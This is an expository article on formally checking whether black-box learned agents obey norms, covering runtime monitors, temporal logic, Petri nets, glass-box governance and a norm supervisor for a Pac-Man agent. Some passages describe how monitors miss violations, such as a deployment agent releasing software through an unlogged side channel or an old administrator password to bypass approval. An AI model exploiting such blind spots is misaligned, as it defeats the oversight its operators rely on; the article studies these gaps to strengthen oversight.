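# Formal verification of norm compliance for learned agents with inaccessible internals

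## What can be checked about an agent from outside

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that every behaviour of a model satisfies a specification. Engineers first applied its best-known automatic form, model checking, to hardware, and later to protocols and software. In those fields, the checker can work from a written design. A learned agent, a program that has learned from data or practice how to choose actions, is harder to verify because no designer wrote its choices down. One kind is the reinforcement-learning policy, which has learned by trial and error which action earns reward in which situation. Another is the language-model agent, a text-generating model connected to tools that let it send messages, run commands or change files.

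People who rely on such an agent usually want to know whether it follows their rules, but looking inside it often does not help. The company that trained the agent may withhold its parameters (the numbers set by training) and sell only access, so that customers send text in and get text and actions back. Even when the parameters are public, there can be billions of them, and there is no general method for turning them into reasons that could be checked against a rule. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a system a white box if a model of it accurately reflects the implementation, a grey box if the model deliberately leaves things out, and a black box if no reliable model exists and one can only watch what the system does. By that standard, an agent with published parameters is still a black box until someone derives from them a model that a checker can handle.

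An agent's behavior can be observed even when its internals are inaccessible. Suppose a software company has an agent that deploys new versions of a program. Developers send it requests, a human reviewer approves or rejects each release, and a log records what the agent receives and does. How much can the company establish from the log alone?

Formal verification in the strict sense would cover every possible run of the agent before it acts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that a model checker must show that all of a system's runs lie within the set a rule admits, whereas a program that checks one run only has to determine whether that run is in the set. Checking one run usually takes far less computation and needs no model of the system, so it works on black boxes. It can be done while the agent acts (runtime checking) or afterwards on a recording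 (post-hoc checking). Either way, the result applies only to the observed run. Testing, which observes runs on chosen inputs, also leaves unobserved runs unchecked.

Continued learning is another reason to check an agent during operation. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment can certify an agent against certain requirements but fall short once it revises its beliefs and aims in an unpredictable environment. Some properties are then difficult or impossible to check fully in advance, even if one repeats the check after each round of learning. Costantini's agents are built from explicit logical rules that a person can read, and the argument is stronger for agents whose rules nobody can read.

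Monitoring does not stop an agent from acting. A program can correctly report an unapproved deployment a second after it happens, but the release is already live. Enforcement means blocking or changing an action before it takes effect, which requires more than observing it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe regimentation, which makes violations impossible, for instance by having the enforcing mechanism block a message. This requires control over the effects of the agent's actions. The alternative is to allow violations and respond with sanctions, which requires the system to be able to observe the violations. In their example, an authority can issue a speeding fine only if it can measure the car's speed.

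### Norms, traces and verdicts

A norm is a rule stating what an agent must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). Alechina and colleagues distinguish norms about states, actions and patterns of behaviour over time. For the deployment agent, "no customer data on the test server" concerns a state, "do not run the command that erases the database" concerns an action, and "do not deploy before approval" concerns an order of events. An agent cannot violate a permission by leaving it unused, so permissions matter in checking for violations mainly as exceptions to prohibitions, as when an approval lifts the ban on deploying.

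A trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's observable inputs, outputs and actions. Formally, it is a sequence of steps, each listing the statements that are true at that step, for example *request* at the first, nothing at the second, *approve* at the third and *deploy* at the fourth. The observation function determines what each step lists by mapping what happened to what the checker is shown. Bollig gives small examples in which whether a fault can be detected depends entirely on this mapping. If a faulty run and a faultless run produce the same sequence of observations, the checker cannot tell them apart. Suppose the deployment agent can also push a release through a side channel that the log does not cover. The log for a week in which it does so may then be identical to the log for a week in which it does not.

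A monitor is a program that reads the trace and returns a verdict. Bauer and colleagues define three verdicts by considering every possible continuation of the finite trace so far, *u*.

- The verdict is *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of *u* complies with the norm.
- The verdict is *violated* if no infinite continuation of *u* complies with it.
- In all other cases the verdict is *inconclusive*.

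Bollig proves that a verdict of satisfied or violated is permanent, and only "inconclusive" can change. Every continuation of a longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter one, so whatever holds for all continuations of the shorter trace also holds for all continuations of the longer one.

To compute verdicts, a monitor needs the norm in a formal language. The usual choice is a temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, and the standard version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

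- **X** *p* ("next *p*"): *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* **U** *q* ("*p* until *q*"): *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that one.
- **F** *p* ("eventually *p*"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- **G** *p* ("always *p*"): *p* holds now and at every later step.

**F** *p* ("eventually *p*") abbreviates *true* **U** *p*, and **G** *p* ("always *p*") abbreviates "not eventually not *p*".

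The formula (not *deploy*) **U** *approve* seems to express the rule that the agent must wait for the reviewer. Bauer and colleagues construct a monitor for a formula of the same form, which requires a program not to start parallel threads before it has finished initialising. Their monitor also works here once the events are renamed. It has three states, each with its own verdict. It starts in the "inconclusive" state and stays there as long as neither event occurs. It then moves permanently to "violated" if *deploy* occurs without *approve*, or to "satisfied" if *approve* occurs first.

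The last move should worry the company, because after a single approval the monitor accepts everything that follows, and the agent can deploy a hundred further releases that nobody has looked at. The monitor correctly checks a formula that misstates the norm. The company meant **G**(*deploy* → *approved*), where *approved* is true at a step if the reviewer has approved the release that the agent is handling at that step. Costantini cites the remark that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in putting runtime verification to use. It is hard here because both formulas read like "never deploy without approval" in English.

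### What a finite trace can settle

Under the corrected formula, a finite trace from the agent's log can refute "never deploy without approval" but cannot confirm it while the agent is still running. One deployment of an unapproved release violates the norm, and nothing that happens later can undo that. If the log shows only approved deployments, even ten thousand of them, the verdict is still "inconclusive" because the next one might be unapproved.

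The norm "eventually delete the data", or **F** *delete*, is the opposite case. Once the agent deletes the data, the norm is satisfied and the monitor can stop. Until then, the verdict is "inconclusive" no matter how much time has passed, because the agent may still delete the data later. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm, even if the agent never deletes the data.

With a deadline, however, the monitor can reach a definite verdict on each request. Suppose the norm is "answer within three steps" and a request arrives at step 10. The monitor checks steps 11, 12 and 13. If the agent answers at any of them, it has met the norm for that request. If it hasn't answered by the end of step 13, it has violated the norm. The general norm, that the agent answers *every* request within three steps, then resembles the approval norm: a single missed deadline refutes it, but a record with no missed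 deadlines doesn't prove that the agent will always comply.

All this assumes that the trace might continue. If the company has shut the agent down permanently and holds the complete log, it can determine whether there was an unapproved deployment and whether the agent ever deleted the data. Post-hoc checking of a finished run can thus reach verdicts that runtime checking could not. Those verdicts apply only to that run and not to a new copy of the same agent, which starts with an empty log.

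Computer scientists have names for these patterns. A safety property rules out some bad thing, and a liveness property requires some good thing. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. Write σ for an infinite trace, σ<sub>i</sub> for its first *i* steps, and αβ for the finite trace α followed by the infinite trace β. A property *P* is a safety property if

for every σ that violates *P*, there is an *i* such that σ<sub>i</sub>β violates *P* for every β.

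In words, every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. The approval norm and the deadline norm are safety properties. *P* is a liveness property if

for every finite α, there is a β such that αβ satisfies *P*.

The deletion norm is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies it.

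Every property *P* is provably the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains *P*, and the liveness property excludes only the traces that the safety property allows and *P* does not. For example, the "until" formula (not *deploy*) **U** *approve* combines "no deployment comes before approval" with "approval eventually comes". A monitor can catch the agent violating the first but not the second. Splitting each norm this way is useful for anyone who has to check an agent from outside, because it isolates the part that no log of a running agent can show to be violated.

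A monitor can confirm the deletion norm if the agent complies, but it can never confirm or refute some other norms. One example is "every request eventually gets an answer", with no deadline, written **G**(*request* → **F** *answer*). After any finite trace, the agent could still satisfy this norm by answering all pending and future requests, or violate it by ignoring a new request forever, so the verdict is always "inconclusive". The same is true of "back up the data again and again without end", **GF** *backup*, which has the form of the standard textbook example.

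Such norms are fairly common. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a collection of specifications of real systems and built a monitor for each. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always returned "inconclusive". (A later passage of the paper gives 44, which is inconsistent with its count of 54 monitorable formulas.) In theory, a monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, but for the 54 monitorable formulas the number of states stayed in the same range as the length.

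A norm is monitorable, roughly, if watching an agent can settle whether it complies. In 2006 Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a norm monitorable after a given finite trace if some continuation still leads to a definite verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) separates two ways of turning this into a property of the norm itself. The strict reading requires that a verdict remain possible after every finite trace, and the lenient reading requires this after at least one. A slightly artificial norm shows the difference: "back up at the second step, or else back up again and again without end". If the agent backs up at the second step, it satisfies the norm immediately. If it does not, only the second part of the norm remains, and no finite trace can settle that part. This norm is therefore monitorable only on the lenient reading. The strict reading is now more common, and both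 Bauer and colleagues and Bollig use it, although according to the guide the lenient one is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks seem to have intended.

Every safety property is monitorable in the strict sense, as are some norms that are neither safety nor liveness properties or that mix the two in less obvious ways. If a monitor for a safety norm never raised an alarm over an endless run, that would imply compliance, but the same inference fails for some other monitorable norms. Consider "either delete the data eventually, or keep it encrypted at every step". This norm is monitorable because deleting the data at any time would conclusively satisfy it. An agent that never deletes the data complies only if it keeps the data encrypted throughout, but the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever whether or not the agent does so. Bauer and colleagues make the same point with a different formula.

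An observer who knows something about the system that produced a trace can reach verdicts earlier. The standard theory, as Bollig sets out, assumes that the observer sees everything and that the system might do anything. But if the company knows that a *freeze* event permanently cancels the agent's credentials, a clean log up to the freeze is enough to confirm "never deploy without approval". A monitor without that knowledge would have to keep waiting. The verdict now depends on the knowledge being correct, and the observer needs some way to write it down.

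### Petri nets

A Petri net is a model of a process, drawn with circles, boxes and arrows. The circles are places, which can hold any number of tokens, drawn as dots. The boxes are transitions, which represent things that can happen. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition may fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds at least one token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to every place its own arrows lead to. The current state of the net is the distribution of tokens over its places, called the marking. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from the initial marking.

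The net for the deployment agent has three places, *Waiting*, *Approvals* and *Live*, and one transition, *deploy*. Arrows lead from *Waiting* and *Approvals* to *deploy*, and from *deploy* to *Live*. At the start, two releases are waiting and the reviewer has granted one approval, so the marking is (2, 1, 0). Both input places hold a token, so *deploy* can fire. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to *Live*, which gives (1, 0, 1). One release is still waiting, but *Approvals* is empty, so *deploy* cannot fire again.

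So only two markings are reachable, and neither has two tokens in *Live*. This is a small proof that in this net a single approval never puts two releases into use. Unlike a monitor's verdict on a log with no violations, it covers everything the net can do.

A transition *approve*, with no input places and one arrow to *Approvals*, lets the reviewer grant more approvals. From (1, 0, 1) it leads to (1, 1, 1), and then *deploy* leads to (0, 0, 2). Since *approve* can fire any number of times, the net now has infinitely many reachable markings, and a proof has to use counting rules for tokens instead of a complete list of markings. All tokens in *Approvals* are alike, so an approval for one release can also be used to deploy another. A coloured Petri net fixes this with tokens that carry data, such as the name of the approved release.

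A proof about a net applies to the agent only if the net corresponds to the agent. With a conventional program, one can try to derive the model from the code, but Costantini observes that people usually do part of the translation into a checker's language by hand, which takes expertise and doesn't guarantee a correct model. If an agent's internals are withheld or unreadable, this translation is impossible, and something else must ensure the correspondence, such as a mechanism through which all the agent's actions must pass. In the example, *deploy* has to stand for every way in which the agent can put software into use. If the agent also holds an old administrator password, two releases can go live on one approval even though the proof about the net is still valid.

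## The glass-box proposal to check values at the inputs and outputs

The norms for the deployment agent were fairly easy to formalise because a log can record approvals and deployments. But people often want a system to be fair or to respect privacy, and a log can't record fairness directly. Someone first has to decide which observable facts would show that a decision was fair. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose a way to do this without access to the system's internals. They place explicit norms on the opaque system's inputs and outputs, and these norms form a "glass box" around it. If the inputs and outputs stay within the box, they write, we can "guarantee that the system adheres to the value".

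Because the norms constrain only inputs and outputs, the same glass box can check a neural network or a hand-written program, and a regulator could use it to compare the two.

### From a value to a test

The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, the people with a stake in the system work out what the value means in their setting. They translate it into norms, and the norms into requirements that a program can test. Each step down has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a mortgage system, they might agree that using only the personal information the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy from the customer's point of view. The requirement is then that no other personal data may enter the system. The result is a hierarchy with values at the top and testable requirements at the bottom, so anyone can trace a failed test back to the value it concerns.

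In the observation stage, someone uses formal verification, simulation or monitoring to check whether the system meets the requirements. If the internals are inaccessible, the remaining options are to run the system on test cases and to monitor it in use.

Aler Tubella and colleagues use fairness in mortgage decisions as their main example. They distinguish fairness between the bank and the customer, fairness between customers, and fairness over time, which a bank would breach by changing its policy drastically without warning. For fairness between the bank and the customer, one norm they suggest is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.

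Violations of this norm are easy to observe. If Ana earns $4,000 a month and her payments would be $1,190, or just under 30%, the system violates the norm by refusing her. Ben earns $3,950 and would pay $1,200, which is slightly over 30%, so the system may accept or refuse him. The norm only forbids refusing people whose payments would be below 30% of their income, so the bank can still lend to someone above that level, for instance a customer rich enough to have plenty left after the payment.

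### What the guarantee covers

The glass-box proposal includes a different norm for fairness between customers. Customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Suppose Ana and Ben are in the same bracket and her loan is $2,000 smaller than his. The bank refused Ben last week, as the 30% norm allowed, and now has to decide on Ana.

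| Decision on Ana | 30% norm | Similar-customers norm |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | satisfied | violated |
| Refuse | violated | satisfied |

Both norms are defensible readings of "fair", and they give opposite verdicts on the same output, whichever output the system produces.

The bank could have avoided this by lending to Ben as well. But then it must also lend to a similar customer who earns $100 less than Ben, and to one who earns $100 less again. With enough applicants in between, it can satisfy both norms only by lending to everyone in the age bracket, whatever they earn. The figures are illustrations and are not presented as the best choices. But other figures would not help much, because any sharp threshold causes this problem when a second norm requires equal treatment on both sides of it.

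So the word "guarantee" is too strong unless the interpretation of the value is stated with it. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, saying that a system adheres to a value "in a specific context" and that the observation stage uses compliance with the requirements as an approximation of compliance with the value. A regulator could use a report that the bank's system is fair by the 30% norm and unfair by the similar-customers norm, but not one that says only that the system is "fair". Even a claim qualified in this way covers only the decisions that someone has observed.

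An interpretation can also stop making sense when circumstances change. The paper gives the example of a norm that caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. If the central bank cuts its rate to zero, the norm forbids the bank to charge any interest. A cap of two points above the central bank's rate would still allow interest after the cut, but the paper suggests it might be too loose to secure much fairness.

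Values can also conflict. In another example, a couple expecting a child plans to switch to part-time work, which would cut their income by 25%. Payments that are now 29% of their income would then be almost 39%. Fairness to the bank seems to require the couple to mention this plan, but under the privacy norm they need not. The authors constructed the tax-agency rule as a compromise for this conflict, and they expect people to disagree with it.

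### Norms that are easy to build in and hard to monitor

According to the glass-box proposal, a norm can be easy to implement and still hard to monitor. A bank can train a neural network on its decisions from recent years, and the network will then tend to treat new customers as the bank treated similar ones. Checking that the network's decisions *never* deviate from similar cases by more than a certain percentage is much harder. Training only makes deviations less likely, so one would want a monitor for this norm.

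The 30% norm needs one application and one decision at a time. The similar-customers norm needs data on many applicants from the same period and region. The authors call comparing each decision with all earlier ones very inefficient. For 10,000 applications there are about 50 million pairs, which is not much work for a computer if similarity means age, income and loan size. The harder part is deciding who is similar. If the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs over temporary staff, who cannot show what they will earn in year three. A monitor for the norm would have to adopt one of these definitions, along with its bias. (Statistical fairness norms raise further problems, which belong with norms that compare several runs.)

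### What others built on the proposal

The 2019 paper contains no implementation and leaves open how to write the requirements formally and how to turn raw pairs of inputs and outputs into statements such as "this decision was fair". The thesis *Auditing the Moral Bounds of AI Systems* partly addresses the second problem. It combines Bayesian generalized linear models, which estimate how an outcome depends on the inputs and how uncertain that estimate is, with propositional logic and formal argumentation. The test case is the fairness of a classifier that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The thesis also adds a way for a human supervisor to intervene when the system leaves the box. The implementation handles only a certain class of scenarios, whereas the original proposal was meant for any system.

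*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies the glass-box proposal to an unarmed military surveillance drone that has no contact with its operator during the flight. Three norms require the drone to stay within its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones and avoid an electronic warfare threat. The paper models the procedures before and after the flight as coloured Petri nets. Before take-off, the operator needs a map, suitable weather, the boundaries for all three norms and an approval. If something is missing, the net loops back until someone supplies it. After landing, a person compares the flight path with the norms and records any violation in a debrief report.

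This design has the advantage that its norms bind the operators as well as the drone. But the authors call their model a toy example, and it skips much of the interpretation stage because the norms come from existing rules of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. It is also much easier to determine whether a drone crossed a line on a map than whether a bank was fair. And because the flight is checked only afterwards, nobody can stop a violation in progress.

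Other norms hold only with some probability or depend on local circumstances. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, consider a medical system that many hospitals use, each with its own protocols. They propose to write a hospital's norms as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The network covers the system's inputs *i*, its output *o* and facts about the context. For each decision the monitor computes

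IOconfl(*o*, *i*) = log [ Pr(*o*) · Pr(*i*) / Pr(*o* and *i*) ],

where the probabilities come from the normative network in the given context. The value is positive if the input makes the output less probable than it was before. The authors adapted this from an older measure, which also reacts to conflicts among the inputs. They subtract those, because a patient with two symptoms that rarely occur together is not the system's fault.

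By default the monitor flags values above 0, but it is doubtful that this is the right threshold. Suppose the network gives a treatment a probability of 95% before the patient's symptoms are known and 90% afterwards. The monitor flags the treatment although the norms still strongly favour it. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the monitor does not flag the treatment. Onnes and colleagues say that a positive value may not be enough to justify a flag and that the threshold needs more analysis. They haven't evaluated the method in practice, which would require a well-researched normative network.

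*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes checking compliance by questioning the system and testing whether its answers are consistent, rather than trusting its account of itself. An "investigator" program chooses a topic, and a "suspect" program wrapped around the learned system returns inputs and descriptions of the resulting outputs. If similar inputs lead to conflicting descriptions, the two answers count as arguments that attack each other. Under the strict criterion, a description must survive in every acceptable set of arguments, and under the lenient one it must survive in at least one. The method thus tests whether a norm holds consistently across similar cases, rather than whether it holds in, for example, 90% of cases.

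The example is a film recommender with one norm: the ten recommendations for an independent action film with a female director must cover at least ten genres. Even this one norm is translated inaccurately. Under the norm, ten genres count as "high variety", but the suspect program applies that label only to more than ten and labels six to ten "medium variety". A list with exactly ten genres therefore satisfies the norm as written but fails the test.

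### Rules with "unless" clauses

A norm such as "close the door for privacy" has exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules to express such norms. A rule consists of a default ("when this happens, do that") followed by any number of "unless" clauses, each with its own condition and usually its own obligation. The framework in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) includes a formal language for these rules, checks their consistency and verifies whether agents comply with them.

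*A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) illustrates the format with a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Each clause overrides the one before it. At 40 °C, the drone has no obligation under this rule if a person is nearby, but it must sound the alarm if nobody is, because the temperature clause applies only when a person is nearby.

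Their system, SLEEC@run.time, enforces such rules while a robot operates. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. After tools have checked the rules for conflicts, an enforcer runs them as an executable formal model to compute the current obligations. An executor translates these into tasks that override the robot's plans. SLEEC@run.time mostly makes the robot perform required actions, whereas a mechanism that blocks messages prevents forbidden ones. It needs no access to the robot's reasoning, but the robot must carry out the tasks.

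In a longer paper, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same authors apply the system to a care robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. They wrote nine rules and refined them with feedback from outside experts. For each clause they list the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. Training with the door open in a warm room, for example, costs privacy and reduces the risk of harm, so the robot first asks the patient's permission. One of the rules concerns a patient who has stopped exercising:

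- Show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them,
- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask on the screen what they want,
- unless they have physical problems from the exercises, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

A nurse who reads this wording would probably assume that physical problems always suspend the session. In the formal version, however, a clause applies only if the conditions of all earlier clauses also hold, so a patient who is in pain but has completed every repetition gets the next exercise a minute later. The authors intend part of this behavior, because they want the robot to try encouragement first so that it can tell low motivation from a physical problem. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control program.

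De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the system in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it effectively ensures adherence to ethical principles and adds negligible execution time, which helps if the checks are to run continuously. Their claim about adherence relies on defining the robot's state as "ethics-respectful" when no rule is triggered, on the assumption that the rules are complete. The experiment can therefore show that the robot does what the rules require, but by that measure, showing the next exercise to the patient in pain counts as adherence.

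### Whether "reasonable" can be formalised

A more general objection is that many legal and ethical terms are hard to formalise. For example, an agent may have to give customers "reasonable" notice of changes. Three days may be enough for a new delivery date but too short for the end of a tenancy. Lawmakers often choose such words deliberately so that someone can judge each case on its facts, which a number fixed in advance prevents. The care robot's rules have the same problem on a small scale, since they mention a room that is "too warm" and the formal model defines this as 26 °C or more for every patient.

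In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella and colleagues, who support the proposal, concede that universally accepted definitions of values are impossible because values depend on context. Technical requirements still need definitions, so they conclude that designers should make theirs explicit. People can then contest them. For example, a temporary worker refused by the bank can argue that the ten-year income criterion is unfair to her. If the bank had only a neural network trained on past decisions, she would first have to find the pattern in its results.

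I think this is a good reply to someone who wants to leave the definitions unstated, but it assumes people can see what an explicit rule implies.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home whose designers programmed it to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on got a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe got +10. In the scenario, there was a fire one night, and the occupants needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights were a bad consequence serving as a means to a good one, so the program ruled out the evacuation, even though its total value was +9.

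Every line of this model was precise and looked like common sense. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval does not make a formalisation correct. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates its occupants in a fire, by day or by night. Such checks strengthen the case for explicit rules, because people who cannot foresee what a formula implies can still object to a home that keeps them inside during a fire.

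Designers can also leave a vague term to a person's judgment. The drone procedures do this by requiring an approval before the flight and a human review after it. A company could require an employee to confirm that the notice is reasonable before the agent sends it. That norm has the same form as "never deploy without approval", and a monitor can check that the employee confirmed, but not whether the employee was right.

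## A game-playing agent supervised by a norm reasoner

The original glass-box paper contained no implementation. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presented a working system with a similar design, which puts a theorem prover into the control loop of a trained agent. Before each move, the "normative supervisor" removes the actions that would break a norm, and the agent chooses among the rest. Like the glass box, the supervisor uses rules of the form "X counts as Y" to connect an abstract norm to things a program can observe. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested the system at greater length.

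The test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells that contains 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Each food pellet earns 10 points, each move loses one point, and clearing the maze earns 500. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game. But when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The main norm in the experiments, "do not eat ghosts", therefore forbids something the game rewards and lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

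The agent learned to play by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. For this agent, the estimate is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but with the supervisor it takes the highest-valued action that the supervisor has left on the list.

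This method enforces compliance without access to the learned weights, but the agent must submit its options and choose only from those the supervisor permits. That is easy to arrange in a game with five actions (four directions and stopping). A language-model agent that can write any command cannot list all its options, so a supervisor would have to judge its proposals one at a time.

### From the game state to a permitted move

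The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic is the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. Rules for the deployment agent illustrate its main parts:

- A *defeasible rule* holds unless something speaks against it: normally, the agent must not deploy.
- A *defeater* blocks such a conclusion without establishing the opposite: approval lifts the ban but does not oblige the agent to deploy.
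- A *strict rule* has no exceptions: during a freeze, the agent must not deploy, even with approval.
- A *superiority relation* says which of two conflicting rules wins: "deploy urgent security fixes" might outrank the general ban.

The theorem prover can prove that something is obligatory only if the conditions of a rule requiring it hold and every opposing rule either has conditions that fail or is overridden by a stronger rule. The logic distinguishes a weak permission, which exists when no rule forbids an action, from a strong permission, which is an explicit exception to a prohibition.

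Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 5), two cells to the north. The supervisor then works as follows.

1. It translates the game state into facts: the two positions, and that the ghost is scared.
2. The ghost could move to (2, 4), the cell just north of Pac-Man. A counts-as rule therefore classifies it as "in range to the north".
3. The norm yields the obligation not to eat the ghost.
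4. Another rule combines this obligation with the scared ghost in range to the north and derives the obligation not to move north.

The supervisor removes "north" from the list. Because the ghost's next move is unknown, the rules are deliberately cautious and count any move that could end in eating the ghost as eating it. If the ghost were in the adjacent cell, even standing still would break the norm, since the ghost might walk into Pac-Man.

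Neufeld and colleagues prove that this procedure returns either an empty list or only compliant actions. Their proof takes the facts and the counts-as rules as given. The facts come from the agent's own perception, which is exact in this game. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex settings the supervisor's reasoning would depend on how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings.

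The counts-as rules missed one case. When Pac-Man reaches a power pellet, the game makes the ghosts scared before it decides who eats whom. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the pellet's cell together, Pac-Man eats a ghost that was not scared when the supervisor checked the move. No rule applied, so the supervisor counted the move as compliant. The researchers discovered this when they investigated how Pac-Man had eaten the blue ghost in an early test of a "vegetarian" norm, which protects only that ghost.

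### States with no compliant action

If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost close by on each side, every available action might end in eating a ghost. The list of compliant actions is then empty, and the supervisor has to find the least bad one. For each action, it adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, runs the prover again and reads from the prover's log how many rules applied and how many were defeated:

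score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

A norm that forbids the action is defeated, which lowers the action's score. The supervisor passes the action with the highest score to the agent. If several actions tie, it passes them all, and the agent picks the one with the highest *Q*. The idea draws on a principle of an ancient Indian philosophical school that when commands conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Kumārila discussed this principle in the seventh century.

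Counting violations is quick, but it treats all rules as equally important, and writing a single ban as two rules doubles its weight. This matters little for the Pac-Man norms, but a company that wanted its deployment agent to choose between a late release and a data leak would need a different score.

Neufeld and colleagues also try to prove which states leave Pac-Man with no compliant action under the "vegan" norm, which protects both ghosts. They find that this happens when Pac-Man has two ways out and a ghost on each side, or when he is in a dead end with a single ghost in front of him. They argue that two ghosts cannot block every direction if three or more are open.

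This last step seems to need the further assumption that the maze has no open two-by-two block of cells, which the proof does not exclude. Only in such a block can a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man reach two of the cells next to him, so the cautious rules may forbid two directions because of one ghost. If the other ghost is right next to Pac-Man, it rules out a third direction and standing still. If Pac-Man has only three open directions, he then has no permitted move. The supervisor's violation records fit the claim fairly well, since almost all the violations were of the corridor kind and the dead end occurred once in two thousand games.

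### Results over a thousand games

For the main experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained agents on 250 games and ran 1,000 games with each set of norms. They compared two learned policies. The "safe" policy was trained without distinguishing scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it avoids both. The "hungry" policy was trained with that distinction and hunts scared ghosts for points.

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
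|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, avoiding power pellets | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, avoiding whole regions around them | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

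With the hungry policy, the vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43. The agent won almost as often as before, and most of the drop in its score came from losing the reward for eating ghosts.

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues reported full compliance for the same norm and policy after 100 games. The longer test used an agent with more training, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but 100 games without a violation were evidently not enough to establish that the agent would never eat a ghost.

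The supervisor doesn't clearly achieve better compliance than training does. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to follow the vegan norm, and it ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, with a slightly higher average score of 1,268.5. The supervised agent ate 0.02 or 0.043 ghosts per game, depending on the policy. The supervisor's advantages are that it records which norms applied to each decision and lets people change the norms without retraining the agent.

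The supervisor is also reasonably fast. On a laptop, the prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per decision and at most 97, for theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules. Finding the least bad action took 45.6 milliseconds on average. Neufeld and colleagues still call the overhead substantive, because the agent queries the supervisor before every action, and they expect problems in applications that process a lot of data very quickly.

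The researchers checked the violation records and found that each violation occurred when no compliant action was available. But a violation may have been avoidable ten moves earlier. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a power pellet, and it can win without eating any power pellets. The supervisor checks one choice at a time and doesn't verify the policy that makes the choices, so the policy can still lead Pac-Man into a corridor where every option violates the norm.

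One remedy is to add norms that forbid the agent to approach such situations. When Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter cells with power pellets, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. The new norm created more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and the policy had not learned that these cells were forbidden. When the supervisor ruled out a move towards a power pellet, the policy's next best move might be to stop, and Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. In a stricter version, the forbidden regions also contained food pellets, so Pac-Man could not win without breaking the norm, and it lost every game.

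Some other supervisors, including ones based on Petri nets, look ahead to avoid dead ends. Neufeld and colleagues list the lack of planning as a shortcoming of their approach and suggest combining the approach with training.

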